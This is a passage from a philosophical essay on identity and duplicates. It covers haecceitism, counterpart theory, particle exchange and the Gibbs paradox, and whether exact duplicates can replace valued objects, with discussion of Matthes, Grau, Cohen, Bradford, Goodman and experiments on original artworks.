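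An anti-haecceitist can accept all of this about the number of spheres, because the statement that there are two things with such-and-such features is purely qualitative and does not specify which two things they are. Kment makes this point in *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals* on behalf of the view he goes on to criticise. The disagreement is therefore about the annihilations, where much of the force of Adams's example comes from the person living on Castor. If both spheres are uninhabited, it is less obvious that it matters which one disappears, or even that there are two possibilities. Someone could reasonably be a haecceitist about persons but not about uninhabited objects such as vases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses restricted positions of this kind, such as accepting that twins could swap roles while denying that regions of space could.

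### One world, two possibilities

David Lewis wanted to keep the intuition about the twins without admitting worlds that differ only in which individual is which, so he used his counterpart theory. On this theory, saying that a thing could have been a certain way means that something suitably similar to it, its counterpart, is that way in some possible world. The counterpart is usually in another world. But Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic"*, allowed that the standard of similarity varies with context and that one thing can have two counterparts in a single world. In some contexts, a thing can have a counterpart besides itself in its own world.

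Applied to the vases, the theory works like this. B resembles A closely enough to be a counterpart of A, and A is likewise a counterpart of B. It is therefore true that A could have had B's whole career while B had A's. What makes it true is the actual world, in which something very like A has B's career. There is no second world in which they have changed parts. (We have to choose the counterparts as a pair. If B could stand in for both vases at once, it would come out true that A and B might both have been the vase in the cupboard.)

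Russell (2013), in *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, illustrates the view with a case in which the universe is wiped out and the last 14 billion years then happen again exactly as before. You might be living in the first round or the second. These are two possibilities for you, but on Lewis's view they belong to one possible world, which contains two people just like you. Lewis called this "haecceitism on the cheap".

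Kment argues that cheap haecceitism has trouble accounting for chance. Suppose that exactly one of two indistinguishable particles is bound to disappear, with an equal chance for each. The chance that the first particle disappears should be one half. But if chances attach to sets of worlds, and every world in which one particle disappears can equally well be described as a world in which the first one does, then the chance that the first particle disappears is 1, and so is the chance that the second one does.

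The obvious repair is to attach chances to worlds paired with a choice of counterparts, which are finer-grained than worlds alone. Kment replies that these pairs now play the role for which philosophers introduced possible worlds, so they are better candidates for the name, and some of them differ haecceitistically. Russell states the problem as a dilemma and then offers a way out. If worlds determine which things are possible, cheap haecceitism is inconsistent, and if they don't, it is unclear why the number of worlds matters. In the case of the vases, Lewis can still explain well why "B could have been the one on the stand all along" sounds true, but it is less clear whether he has avoided haecceitism or only renamed it.

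### Counting particles

Physicists care whether exchanging two exactly similar things makes a difference because they have to count arrangements. Take two particles of the same kind and two boxes, and suppose that every arrangement is equally likely. If the particles carry labels, there are four arrangements: both in the left box, both in the right box, and two with one particle in each box.

In quantum theory the count depends on the kind of particle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* gives three arrangements for bosons, a class that includes photons, because having one in each box now counts only once. For fermions, which include electrons, there is one arrangement, since two fermions of a kind cannot be in the same state. These counts lead to different predictions about how often each result occurs:

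| | Both left | Both right | One in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled particles | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Experiments on real particles agree with the quantum counts. In the mathematics, exchanging two bosons of the same kind leaves the description of their joint state unchanged, and exchanging two fermions multiplies it by −1, which has no measurable effect. This suggests that there is no fact about which boson is in which box, but does not prove it. A haecceitist can say that the particles are individuals, and that the laws of nature allow them only joint states in which an exchange makes no difference.

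A similar problem arose before quantum theory. In the 1870s the physicist J. Willard Gibbs considered what happens when gases mix. A partition divides a box in half, with *N* molecules on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If one side holds argon and the other neon, removing the partition lets them mix. The entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe, rises by 2*Nk* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If both sides hold argon, removing the partition has no noticeable effect. Sliding it back restores the original condition, so the entropy should not rise.

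Yet if we count the argon molecules as though each had a label, we get the same increase as before. Each of the 2*N* molecules now has twice as much room, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 2²ᴺ. This is the Gibbs paradox. The remedy is to stop counting rearrangements of similar molecules as different. We divide by *N*! for each half of the box before the partition comes out, and by (2*N*)! afterwards. The change in entropy is then

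Δ*S* = *k* ln [2²ᴺ × (*N*!)² / (2*N*)!] ≈ 0,

because for large *N* the factorials almost exactly cancel the 2²ᴺ.

The remedy is weak evidence that exactly similar molecules lack identities, because it also works for things that are not exactly similar. The fat globules in milk are all slightly different, yet pouring two glasses of the same milk together produces no measurable entropy of mixing. The entropy of mixing depends on whether our description keeps track of the differences, so the paradox bears much more on how we choose a description than on whether a molecule has a thisness.

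### From particles to vases

Particle physics might seem to settle whether the houseguest changed anything by swapping A and B. Suppose A and B were perfect physical duplicates, with the same number of atoms of each kind in the same internal quantum state. Swapping them would then amount to exchanging every electron, proton and neutron in A with its counterpart in B. If each exchange leaves the physical state unchanged, so does the whole series. Apart from any traces of the houseguest's activities, a complete physical description of the house in the morning would match the one from the evening before.

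But no real pair of vases meets this condition. A one-kilogram vase contains roughly 3 × 10²⁵ atoms, and two vases from the same mould will differ in the number of atoms, in their tiny cracks and in how their atoms are vibrating. Swapping them therefore changes the physical state qualitatively, for example by putting a slightly heavier vase on the stand. A workshop could not avoid this by copying A perfectly, because quantum theory forbids a machine that copies an arbitrary unknown state while leaving the original intact. If such a machine worked for two different states, then given a combination of the two it would produce a pair of linked systems instead of two independent copies. So exchange symmetry has a clear consequence only for duplicates far more exact than any that people make.

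A haecceitist can still say that the physical description of such ideal duplicates leaves something out. Describing Ashby's pendulum by its angle alone also left something out, but the pendulum's next movement revealed that omission. The vases' behavior could never reveal one, because either vase would do the same thing on the stand. This does not refute the haecceitist, but it means that nobody could have a physical reason for adding the missing fact.

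Coin tosses are not evidence for haecceitism. Two new pennies tossed together come up one head and one tail about half the time, as the labelled count predicts, and not a third of the time, as they would if they behaved like bosons. But we can tell the pennies apart by where they are and how they got there, so "left penny heads, right penny tails" is a different outcome from the reverse even for an anti-haecceitist.

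Vases have paths too, which suggests a way to reconcile the two intuitions about the swap. Adams separated the question of whether thisness is qualitative from the question of what makes something the same thing over time. He noted that even if two things are indiscernible, the identity of each over time might consist in continuity or causal connections between its successive stages. If that is right for vases, the one on the stand in the morning is B because a continuous path connects it to the cupboard. A description of a single moment does not include that path, so the house can be back in its old state even though a different vase is on the stand.

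### The argument from history

But should a description of the present leave out the past? Go back to the case in which A breaks on Tuesday and someone puts B in its place. The owner might argue as follows that things are not as they were on Monday:

1. After the replacement, it is true that A broke.
2. If a state includes facts about the past, no earlier state ever returns.
3. If a state does not include facts about the past, an earlier state can return in principle, but memories, shards, records and dispersed heat usually prevent it.

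On either understanding of "state", then, Monday's state has almost certainly not returned.

Hardly anyone should dispute the first premise. Even the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who suggested that past events become mere possibilities once all their effects have died out, would count A's accident as a fact for as long as it has effects. Anti-haecceitists have no special reason to object either, since the owner can say, without naming A, that a vase broke in this hallway on Tuesday. That is still true on Wednesday and was not yet true on Monday.

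The second premise applies too widely. If a state includes every fact about the past, then no state ever returns, even without an accident. A vase untouched since Monday has two more days of history by Wednesday, so it too would be in a new state. An owner who thinks the accident made a difference cannot rely on this premise, because it would also put a house that had no accident in a new state.

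The owner could include only some facts about the past, but then the premise is no longer always true. For example, "The vase on the stand has never been broken" was true on Monday. If someone had put the glued vase back on the stand on Tuesday evening, it would have become false, then true again once B replaced that vase. But no replacement can make "No vase has ever broken in this hallway" true again, just as none can reset the running count of A's breakages mentioned earlier. People who design formal models of actions can choose whether to record such facts in a state. The owner has to decide which of them should count, and she needs a reason to care about A's particular past to do so.

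Adams described a stranger exception, a perfectly cyclical universe in which infinitely many indiscernible events come before and after each event. Monday in one cycle then has exactly the same qualitative past as Monday in the next, so even a state that included the whole qualitative past would return. To deny that it returned, the owner would have to insist that the cycle is a different one, which does require haecceitism. Russell's reset does not help her opponent in this way, because the second round has a whole earlier round in its past and the first does not.

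The evidence on the remaining premise, the third, mostly supports the owner. Replacing a vase leaves traces, which may include a shard under the radiator, a clean circle in the dust on the cupboard shelf, and an email to the insurer. Removing one trace tends to create others. Somebody who takes the shards to the dump leaves footprints and uses petrol. Even erasing a single bit of a computer's memory at room temperature must release about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, if the bit was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1.

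The heat from the fall is much harder to recover. A one-kilogram vase that falls one metre releases about 10 joules, almost all of which warms the floor and the air. At room temperature this raises the entropy by about 0.03 joules per kelvin, which multiplies the number of possible microscopic arrangements by a number with roughly 10²¹ digits. The heat could in principle become concentrated again. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that an isolated mechanical system confined to a limited space will almost always return as close as we like to its starting state. But for anything the size of a hallway, this would take vastly longer than the age of the universe, and it is doubtful that the universe as a whole meets his conditions.

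Someone who thinks B has put things right can accept all of this and still object to the word "usually". The traces prevent a return to the earlier state only if the description of that state includes them, and a description of what a visitor would notice from the door does not. If the description includes the owner's memory, she would have to forget what happened for the state to return.

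## Why an exact duplicate may not make good a loss

The owner may accept that the hallway is back in Monday's state in every respect a visitor could check, and still feel that she has lost something because she wanted A and has B. Whether that feeling is reasonable depends on what made A valuable.

### What "irreplaceable" means

Something is irreplaceable if people value it in such a way that no substitute, not even an exact duplicate, fully makes up for its loss. In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Erich Matthes (2013) proposes that an object is irreplaceable if and only if nothing that could plausibly stand in for it would be valuable in the same way. By contrast, people accept any other item of the same kind and amount in place of a fungible thing. If Matthes's umbrella is stolen, for example, he wants another umbrella but has no regrets about the old one.

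Whether things are fungible depends on why people value them, not on how alike they are. A shopkeeper will take either a crisp ten-dollar bill or a torn one, because people value bills for what they buy. But a widow who drops her wedding ring down a drain does not get it back when the jeweller gives her an indistinguishable one from the same tray, because she values hers for who put it on her finger.

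An object can pass Matthes's test only because it is rare. As he points out, the last umbrella in the world would pass if nobody could make another. An exact duplicate of that umbrella, if one turned up, would be just as good, but a duplicate of the widow's ring would not be, even if the shop had sold many of them.

Price is also a poor guide to whether a thing can be replaced. A gold bar is expensive but fungible, while a child's drawing may be worth nothing to anyone but the parents, who would not swap it for a perfect copy. Being irreplaceable does not make a thing especially important, either. If two Warhol prints from one series are valuable in exactly the same way, neither is irreplaceable by Matthes's test, but burning one would still be very bad. In 1944 the writer Harold Nicolson declared that he would let his own sons die to save St Mark's, on the principle that irreplaceable things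 matter more than replaceable ones. Matthes finds this distasteful, and it is hard to disagree.

### Missy and the swapped friend

Christopher Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* gives the fullest account of why people refuse duplicates. It opens with the wealthy owners of a dog named Missy, who paid for a 2.3-million-dollar project to clone her. They knew that the clone would not be Missy, but they hoped to go on loving in the new dog whatever they had loved in the old one. Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough, though some critics called them too sentimental.

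Grau imagines what the dog Missy might say to her owners if she could. She complains that if their love can move so easily to another dog with the same shiny coat and playful temper, then perhaps they never loved *her*. They seemed to love her even when she had a mangy coat and a tendency to incontinence. She does not want to be replaceable in the way a toaster is, by any other that works as well. Some readers will doubt that a dog is entitled to this complaint, but Grau needs them to concede only that it would make sense coming from a person.

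In Plato's *Symposium*, the comic playwright Aristophanes says that human beings were once round creatures whom Zeus cut in two, and that love is the search for one's own missing half. Socrates answers with a speech he attributes to the priestess Diotima. She argues that people love only what is good, not what is theirs, since they will have a hand or foot cut off if they think it is bad for them. A lover starts with one beautiful body, notices that other bodies have the same beauty, and moves on to souls and then to the sciences. If she is right, anyone as good as the beloved, including an exact duplicate, would do as well, and anyone better would be preferable. The classicist Gregory Vlastos objected that this leaves no room for loving a whole person, including the parts that are ridiculous or mean.

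Blaise Pascal similarly concluded that "we never love anyone, but only qualities". A man who loves a woman for her beauty, he argued, will stop loving her if smallpox destroys it, though she survives. Pascal could likewise lose the judgement or memory that someone loves him for and still be himself. Without any such qualities, only a bare soul would remain, which nobody could love.

Grau replies with a thought experiment. A close friend is moving permanently to a planet exactly like Earth, where she will carry on with her plans and do just as well. You will never hear from her again, but an exact physical and psychological duplicate, made just before the switch, will take over her job and her friendships. Grau expects most people to find this disturbing, even though the duplicate has every quality the friend has. For anyone who does not, he reverses the roles, so that you are leaving and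 your friend is unconcerned because a duplicate of you is on its way. Most people would find that insulting.

If these reactions are common, Pascal was wrong about what people do love, whatever they ought to love. When people are reluctant to accept even an exact duplicate in place of a thing, Grau calls the value they place on it "unique value". The name is slightly misleading, because the attitude does not require the beloved to be unlike everyone else. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. He was not sure how he would react, but he was sure he would not conclude that his love for his daughter had been based on a mistake. Grau (2015) says in *L'amour* that the value itself is one of a kind, in the sense that it does not transfer to anyone else.

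That still leaves Pascal's dilemma, in which we love either a collection of qualities, which could recur, or a featureless something underneath them. Grau rejects both options, drawing on the American philosopher Saul Kripke. A table is the thing that *has* the qualities of being wooden and brown, not a bundle of those qualities or a mysterious object behind them. People can love a person in the same way, as a particular token and not as a type.

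Matthes distinguishes what someone values from why they value it. When he goes out in the rain, he values the umbrella in his hand because it will keep him dry. That reason is general and applies to a whole roomful of umbrellas, but he still values this particular one. Similarly, someone who loves a person for general reasons still loves that particular person. It is harder to explain why they should refuse to extend the same love to a second person who fits the same reasons.

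### Testing the argument from the swap

The swap supports an argument about value in general:

1. The duplicate shares all of the friend's intrinsic qualities.
2. You lose something of value in the swap, and the duplicate does not make it good.
3. If all of a thing's value rested on its intrinsic qualities, an exact duplicate would have the same value, and you would lose nothing.
4. So some value does not rest on intrinsic qualities.

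The third premise comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that if a thing has intrinsic value, anything exactly like it has that value to the same degree. This is close to a definition, so there is little to gain by attacking it.

The first premise is true by stipulation, but people may not fully accept it, because they have a lifetime's experience of copies that fall short, such as replica paintings that look flat. Their unease about the swapped friend may only reflect how unlikely a perfect copy is. Grau answers that someone could become fully convinced that perfect duplicates were possible and still feel exactly as before. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about an imaginary case, and people may stay suspicious of a copy even when they are told it is perfect. The ring is better evidence. The jeweller's ring matches the widow's for all her purposes and is probably less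 scratched, so a flaw in the copy cannot be why she does not want it.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Your friend is alive and well on the other planet, so the world has not lost her. Grau specifies that you have lost something valuable *to you*. A critic can grant that you will be miserable but deny that your misery reveals any value beyond your friend's good qualities, which her duplicate shares. According to *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008), a blog post about a workshop on the subject, the utilitarian Peter Singer suspects that such intuitions show only contingent human biases. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a gentler explanation. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even fairly neutral things, and breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to favour an object that somebody is attached to.

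The pain of a loss does not seem to be all that matters. If it were, a pill that dissolved the attachment would fully compensate you, yet few people would want their friends to take it. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* considers parents who could exchange their child, Ada, for Eva, a child with better qualities. If they agreed for that reason, we would doubt that they had loved Ada, and a pill that made the exchange painless would do little to remove that doubt.

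People sometimes get over losses surprisingly fast. Matthes discusses Robert Kraut's example of Linus, from the *Peanuts* comic strip, who loses his security blanket. He rejects every substitute at first, but after four days he has bonded with a new one. Matthes also cites Dan Moller's observation that people who lose a spouse tend to be resilient and to remarry quickly. Such recovery is only weak evidence that the spouse was replaceable, because someone can have good reason to begin a new relationship without regarding the new partner as a stand-in for the old one. Refusing substitutes doesn't prove that something is irreplaceable either, since a person could refuse substitutes for a teaspoon. Matthes therefore asks for a reason to refuse them. Without one, he thinks, we "merely harbor an unjustified bias".

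Grau suggests that a duplicate may not make good the loss of a friend because it lacks the history you shared with her. Your friend chose to do things with you. The duplicate will remember those years as vividly as she does but had no part in them. Grau admits that shared choices cannot be the whole explanation, since a mother is attached to an infant who is not yet capable of responsible choices. He also warns against treating a person like the Liberty Bell, which is irreplaceable because of its history. A person's history, he says, matters because *she* does, and it distinguishes her from her duplicate.

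This gives the second premise more support than a bare feeling would. It will not persuade someone who thinks that remembering a history is as good as having had it, and Derek Parfit argues for a similar view about one's own future in his work on survival. But anyone who thinks remembering a history is as good as having had it would also have to say that the widow's husband might as well have given her the other ring.

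The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because something that a duplicate cannot replace may still be replaceable by another object with the right history. Something has final value if it is valuable as an end and not only as a means. The child's drawing shows that final value need not be intrinsic, since it may have hardly any artistic merit, and the child's parents treasure it for its own sake because of who drew it. But final value that rests on history is not always unique. Grau imagines a collector who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played. She will turn down a newly made duplicate, since Hendrix never touched it, but will happily trade one Hendrix guitar for another. A second collector wants only the one he played at Woodstock. Both refuse the duplicate, so their refusal does not show which of them regards her guitar as irreplaceable. To show that a particular object is irreplaceable,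 the argument needs the further premise that nothing else has the history that matters.

### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, not only those we are personally attached to, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing that are not just a matter of how much value it contains.

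In personal valuing, someone values a thing because of its special relation to them. Cohen's example was an eraser he had carried throughout his academic career. He would have hated to lose it, even if he could have replaced it with one of the same off-round shape and dingy colour. In particular valuing, someone values a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, without any such relation. Cohen thought there was some reason not to scrape the pigment off a good painting to make a better one, even if a stranger had finished the first painting only five minutes ago.

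Cohen's argument is about how to respond properly to value. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a marginally better one has treated the first as a mere container for beauty. It makes sense to say "I shall value this until something better comes along", but nobody can decide to cherish something on those terms. Despite this bias, Cohen allowed that it could be right to pull down an old building to make way for the greatest building ever, though a conservative of his kind might still be distraught at the demolition.

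Particular valuing would give the owner of vase A a reason to mourn it even if she bought it last week. Matthes doubts that there is any such reason. He points out that umbrellas are distinct objects too, and asks why each fine painting has value as a particular while each umbrella does not. The only apparent answer is that umbrellas seem replaceable, but that is the difference the theory was supposed to explain. Some things with intrinsic value, such as wildflowers, also seem replaceable, yet Cohen has to count each flower as irreplaceable. If a child runs off with a bunch you picked, you can pick another from the same field and have lost nothing worth regretting.

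Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, restates Cohen's principle so that it covers everything valuable as more than a means, including things whose value comes from their history. He then asks whether the principle follows from Cohen's point about containers. Suppose you pick up a ten-dollar bill from the pavement just as one of your own blows away and lands in the hands of the person who dropped the first. Neither of you has anything to regret, and Cohen can explain this by saying that money is only a means. Now suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while acquiring another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Neither dress is a mere means, but Nebel still does not find it obvious that you have more to regret than in the money case. He seems right, because a person can respect both dresses for what they are and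 still be willing to exchange them. Cohen therefore needs a further argument to show that respecting a valuable thing means refusing to exchange it.

Nebel's other objection concerns restoration. Only the first book of Aristotle's *Poetics* survives. Suppose scholars found a fake second book, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and we could recover Aristotle's own text by destroying it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so. But Cohen's principle favours whatever already exists, so it protects the fake and gives us no reason to recover the original. It would likewise protect B in the hallway as soon as B existed.

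Nebel prefers to ground the bias in what is good for the thing itself. If someone kills a person and creates another who is just as happy, the victim gains nothing. This is a powerful explanation of why people are not interchangeable, but it applies to vases only if something can be good for a vase. Nebel is inclined to accept that artworks and artefacts have a good of their own, but many readers will not be.

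Cohen aimed his paper partly at consequentialists, who judge actions by how much good they bring about. They can reply, as Sass explains in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, by counting historical significance as a source of final value. An old building is then worth more than its architecture suggests, and keeping it may produce the most value. The reply works less well for the five-minute-old painting, but the intuition about that painting is also weaker. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* reports a remark from the workshop that we feel no pull to cherish valuable things so far away that their light can never reach us. If so, we may be moved by some connection with a thing rather than by its mere existence.

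### History without irreplaceability

Matthes rejects the common assumption that whatever people value for its history must be irreplaceable, because several existing things may already share the history that matters. If you value a set of spoons because they were your great-grandmother's, any spoon in the set can replace another. Matthes does accept that nobody can manufacture a history, so no workshop can produce another desk on which Thomas Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence.

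A spoon is not irreplaceable just because it has its own history. Every umbrella has one too, and if any difference in history were enough, everything would be irreplaceable. Matthes describes a man who treats every object he has ever handled as a relic. According to Matthes, the man mistakes differences between objects for differences in value.

He supports this with an imagined case in which your grandfather's ring divides like a cell, leaving you with two rings that share the same past. Each could now replace the other, but you would still value both for their history as you valued the original, even if they kept dividing. One can doubt whether either ring would be your grandfather's, as with the amoeba earlier, but the spoon example supports the same point and does not require an object to divide. Conversely, the only key to a lockbox may be impossible to replace even if nobody cares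 about its past. So irreplaceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for historical value. Matthes thinks historical objects give people contact with a time they cannot visit, as Jefferson's desk does because it existed then and still exists now.

An owner whose grandmother carried vase A across a border may value it as something that made that journey. Vase B, an exact duplicate, may then do for her everything that A did if her grandmother carried it in the same trunk, but it cannot if it spent those years in a shop, even though it looks the same as A in both cases.

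In his dissertation, *Engaging with the Past* (2013), Matthes goes further and argues that reasons to preserve a thing depend on reasons to engage with it. He claims there would be no reason to keep even the *Mona Lisa* if nobody could ever look at it, though Cohen would presumably have disagreed.

### Uniqueness and the last Stradivarius

Several philosophers have suggested that being one of a kind makes a valuable thing more valuable. It does not make just anything valuable. A toothbrush bent out of shape by a factory fault may be unique, but it does not belong in a museum. But a rare misprinted stamp seems to gain value from its rarity.

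Gwen Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, argues that the value of uniqueness conflicts with a principle most moral philosophers accept, that there is always some reason to bring about more of what is good. About 650 Stradivarius instruments survive. If being the only one would make a Stradivarius better, then by that principle there is some reason to destroy the other 649. The loss would far outweigh the gain, but Bradford thinks there is no reason at all to destroy them.

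A defender could say that uniqueness adds so little value that the reason is too weak to notice, but a tiny increase in value could not justify how much more carefully we would treat the last Stradivarius. Musicians now take these instruments on planes and in taxis. If only one were left, people would go to extraordinary lengths to protect it, and Bradford says she would take a bullet for it.

Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, appeals instead to a different kind of uniqueness. Some properties can no longer be acquired. For example, nothing that Antonio Stradivari did not make can now come to have been made by him. Bradford calls a thing's value irreplaceable when the thing is good because of such properties. To avoid listing "made by Stradivari" and thousands of similar items as basic goods, she adds that the thing is good for some general reason, such as being an antique or showing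 great talent, and that it meets this general description because of facts about its past that cannot recur. A dirty penny also has a past that cannot recur, but nothing good about the penny depends on it.

Irreplaceable value then has two measures. The amount depends on how good the thing is, so a Monet has more than a mediocre painting. The degree depends on how few such things remain. Bradford illustrates this with the curve

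*y* = 100/*x*,

where *x* is the number remaining and *y* is the strength of the reason to protect each one. For one of 650 instruments, *y* is about 0.15. For one of the last two it is 50, and for the last it is 100. She does not claim that the real relationship has exactly this form. What matters is that destroying 649 instruments raises the degree for the survivor without adding to the amount of value, so it gives nobody a reason to start.

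The two measures may not be separate. Losing the last Stradivarius may be so much worse than losing one of 650 because it would also end the kind, and nobody would ever hear a Stradivarius again. This explanation needs only one measure, and it doesn't require the last violin to have more value in it. Destroying the others would not improve the survivor, though the kind's survival would then depend on it alone.

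Bradford also disagrees with Matthes about the Warhol prints. A collector who loses one print can accept another from the series, so Matthes infers that neither is irreplaceable. Bradford answers that the collection may be complete again, but the world has one fewer Warhol and nobody can make more. Matthes is asking whether a person who has lost something has reason to accept a substitute, while Bradford is asking whether anyone can make good the loss to the world.

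Bradford separates impersonal irreplaceable value, which gives everyone reason to protect a thing, from the personal kind. A child's drawing on the fridge gives other people a reason to be careful with it, but for the parents' sake, not the drawing's. Bradford suggests in passing that the difference might be only one of amount. Villalba Cuesta, in *Why The Rose Matters*, argues that it is a difference in kind. Her example is Saint-Exupéry's Little Prince, who weeps when he finds five thousand roses just like the one he left at home. She argues that his own rose is irreplaceable for him because it makes him feel secure and he needs it, which is a fact about what is good for him. Neither of Bradford's papers claims to explain the value of persons, which seems to come from something all persons share and does not seem to come in amounts.

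### What someone who offers a substitute owes

Suppose a neighbour knocked A off its stand and now offers B as a replacement. A held flowers, looked good in the hallway and would have sold for a certain price. B does all of this too. If the owner cared only about these things, the neighbour has made good the loss. She would need another reason to insist on A.

If she valued A because her grandmother carried it, and B has no such past, B makes up for only part of the loss. The neighbour could add money. Matthes points out that things can be valuable in quite different ways and still be comparable, so she might reasonably decide that B and a cheque leave her no worse off overall, though they would not give her back what she lost. Only A's pieces still have its history, so the neighbour should at least ask her before throwing them away. Beyond that, he can offer only an admission and an apology.

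He also should not put B on the stand without telling her. He may not know what she valued A for, and a secret swap stops her from deciding whether to accept a substitute. She would go on feeling close to her grandmother through a vase her grandmother never saw, much as the buyer of a forgery admires a painter who didn't paint it. If he had destroyed the last Stradivarius, settling with its owner would not be enough, because on Bradford's account everyone had a reason to want it kept.

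Regret can still be reasonable. Bradford imagines that a demon destroys the Sistine Chapel and that the best living artists fill a new chapel with even more impressive work. There would still be reason to mourn the old one. A commenter on *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* remarks that people give up cherished things for better ones all the time, reluctantly and with great regret, and that doing so is not incoherent. Accepting B therefore does not show that the owner never cherished A.

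The doubtful cases are those where the substitute is valuable in the same way as the original, like Diana's second dress or a vase from the same trunk. In these cases the owner has no loss left to make good. She can still be sorry that A broke, as anyone might be sorry that a Warhol was burned on a bonfire, but her regret is no reason to ask the neighbour for anything more.

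## Original artworks, rebuilt buildings and restored landscapes

A collector who has lost a Warhol print may accept another from the same series, but probably not an equally good print that a stranger made last week. With a novel, it doesn't matter who printed the copy as long as the words are right, so a reader who leaves *Middlemarch* on a train can buy the same novel again at any bookshop.

### Works that nobody can forge

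The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known account of this difference in *Languages of Art* (1968), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) ranks as a turning point in the philosophy of art. He called a work autographic if even the most exact duplicate does not count as genuine, and allographic if any correct copy does. Paintings are autographic. Etchings are too, even though one etching can exist in many copies, because a genuine Rembrandt etching must be printed from Rembrandt's own plate. Novels and most musical compositions are allographic. A forger can fake a novel's manuscript but not the novel itself, because any text that matches it letter for letter is a genuine copy of the novel.

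Goodman traced the difference to notation. An alphabet gives readers a definite test for whether two texts are spelled the same way, and the test ignores ink, paper and typeface. In this respect it resembles the state equality tests described earlier. Painting has no alphabet. Any difference between two canvases, however small, might matter, so the only way to identify Rembrandt's *Lucretia* is to find the object that Rembrandt painted. (Digital files look more like texts, and D'Cruz and Magnus (2014), in *Are digital images allographic?*, defend Goodman's distinction against the charge that digital images destroy it.)

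Buyers do not always follow the distinction. Photographers can make any number of prints from a negative, yet dealers sell numbered editions. Adler (2023) argues that the art market's idea of authenticity is often arbitrary and "a mutually agreed upon fiction", which has now spread to NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for things that anyone can copy. If she is right, buyers can treat one copy as the original even when nothing about the work requires it.

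Goodman also asked whether a forgery matters if nobody can see the difference. Suppose the *Lucretia* hangs beside a superb copy, and a visitor can tell which is which only from the labels. Goodman thought the two pictures already differed aesthetically for her, because she may later learn to tell them apart by looking. Knowing that they have different makers gives her evidence that there is a difference to learn, and so a reason to look at them differently now, as practice.

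Goodman's main evidence was the case of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger who sold his own paintings as Vermeers in the 1930s and 1940s and fooled leading experts. After he confessed, people could group his pictures together and compare them with real Vermeers, which made the fakes much easier to spot. Goodman still thought a copy could be better than its original, and that Rembrandt's copy of a picture by his teacher Pieter Lastman might well be.

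One objection is that this gives the visitor a reason to look harder, but no reason to want the original. It also depends on the chance of a visible difference. If she knew that no one could ever tell the pictures apart, she would have nothing to practise for. Goodman could answer that nobody can know this. But the widow who refused the jeweller's identical ring was not hoping to notice a difference one day, and people may likewise care who painted a picture for reasons that have little to do with looking.

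The philosopher Denis Dutton offered one such reason. He regarded a work of art as the result of a performance, so a forger misrepresents what somebody achieved. He compared forgery to a dazzlingly fast piano recording that an engineer turns out to have sped up. Learning this doesn't change the sound, but the listener was admiring something the pianist never did. Dutton's account explains why a forgery would matter even if connoisseurs never learned to detect it.

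### Experiments with originals and duplicates

Psychologists have tested whether people think this way. In Newman and Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012), participants in five experiments read hypothetical stories in which someone duplicated an original object, then judged what the objects were worth. The researchers varied the kind of object (a painting or a piece of furniture, for example) and how the original and the duplicate came about. In one story, two painters produced almost identical landscapes. Participants valued the later painting less if its maker had copied the earlier one than if the resemblance was a coincidence.

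Dutton's theory predicts that result, since only the copyist has skipped the creative work. Newman and Bloom also found support for what they call contagion, the idea that an artist's touch leaves something of the artist in the object. Other work suggests that neither idea applies to everything people make. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* describes research by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith in which people treated artworks, but not tools, as extensions of their makers. *Mind in the Object* reports six further experiments and concludes that people prefer originals when an object expresses something and its maker seems to have controlled how it turned out.

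These explanations are hard to separate from rarity. An original painting is usually both the only one of its kind and the one the artist touched, though *The Vanity of Small Differences* questions whether rarity has much to do with the preference for originals. The participants were also pricing imaginary objects, and someone who gives a copy a low price may only be predicting what other buyers would pay.

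Young children know little about art prices, so Hood and Bloom's *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* is a useful comparison. They showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. It was a conjurer's cabinet, and a hidden accomplice supplied the replicas. Some children brought an ordinary favourite toy, and others brought the toy or blanket they took to bed every night. Those who brought a bedtime object were less willing to accept a replacement. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of them refused to let the machine copy it, and most of the rest wanted the original back.

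A child might suspect that the copy would smell wrong, much as an adult might doubt that a swapped friend is really a perfect duplicate. That worry applies less to a second study, in which the children had no earlier experience with the object. They often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but not when they were told the object was precious because it was silver. Children of that age apparently already distinguish an object's past from what it is made of. An experiment cannot settle whether they have good reason to care about the past, which is a question for Grau and Matthes.

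### Mending the *Pietà*

Conservators face a harder choice than collectors because part of a damaged original survives. In 1972 László Toth struck Michelangelo's *Pietà* in St Peter's Basilica fifteen times with a nine-pound hammer, breaking the Madonna's arm in several places, knocking off her nose and chipping her eye and veil. According to Wreen (1985), the director of the Vatican Museum, Redig de Campos, decided on integral restoration before he knew exactly which parts he would need to replace.

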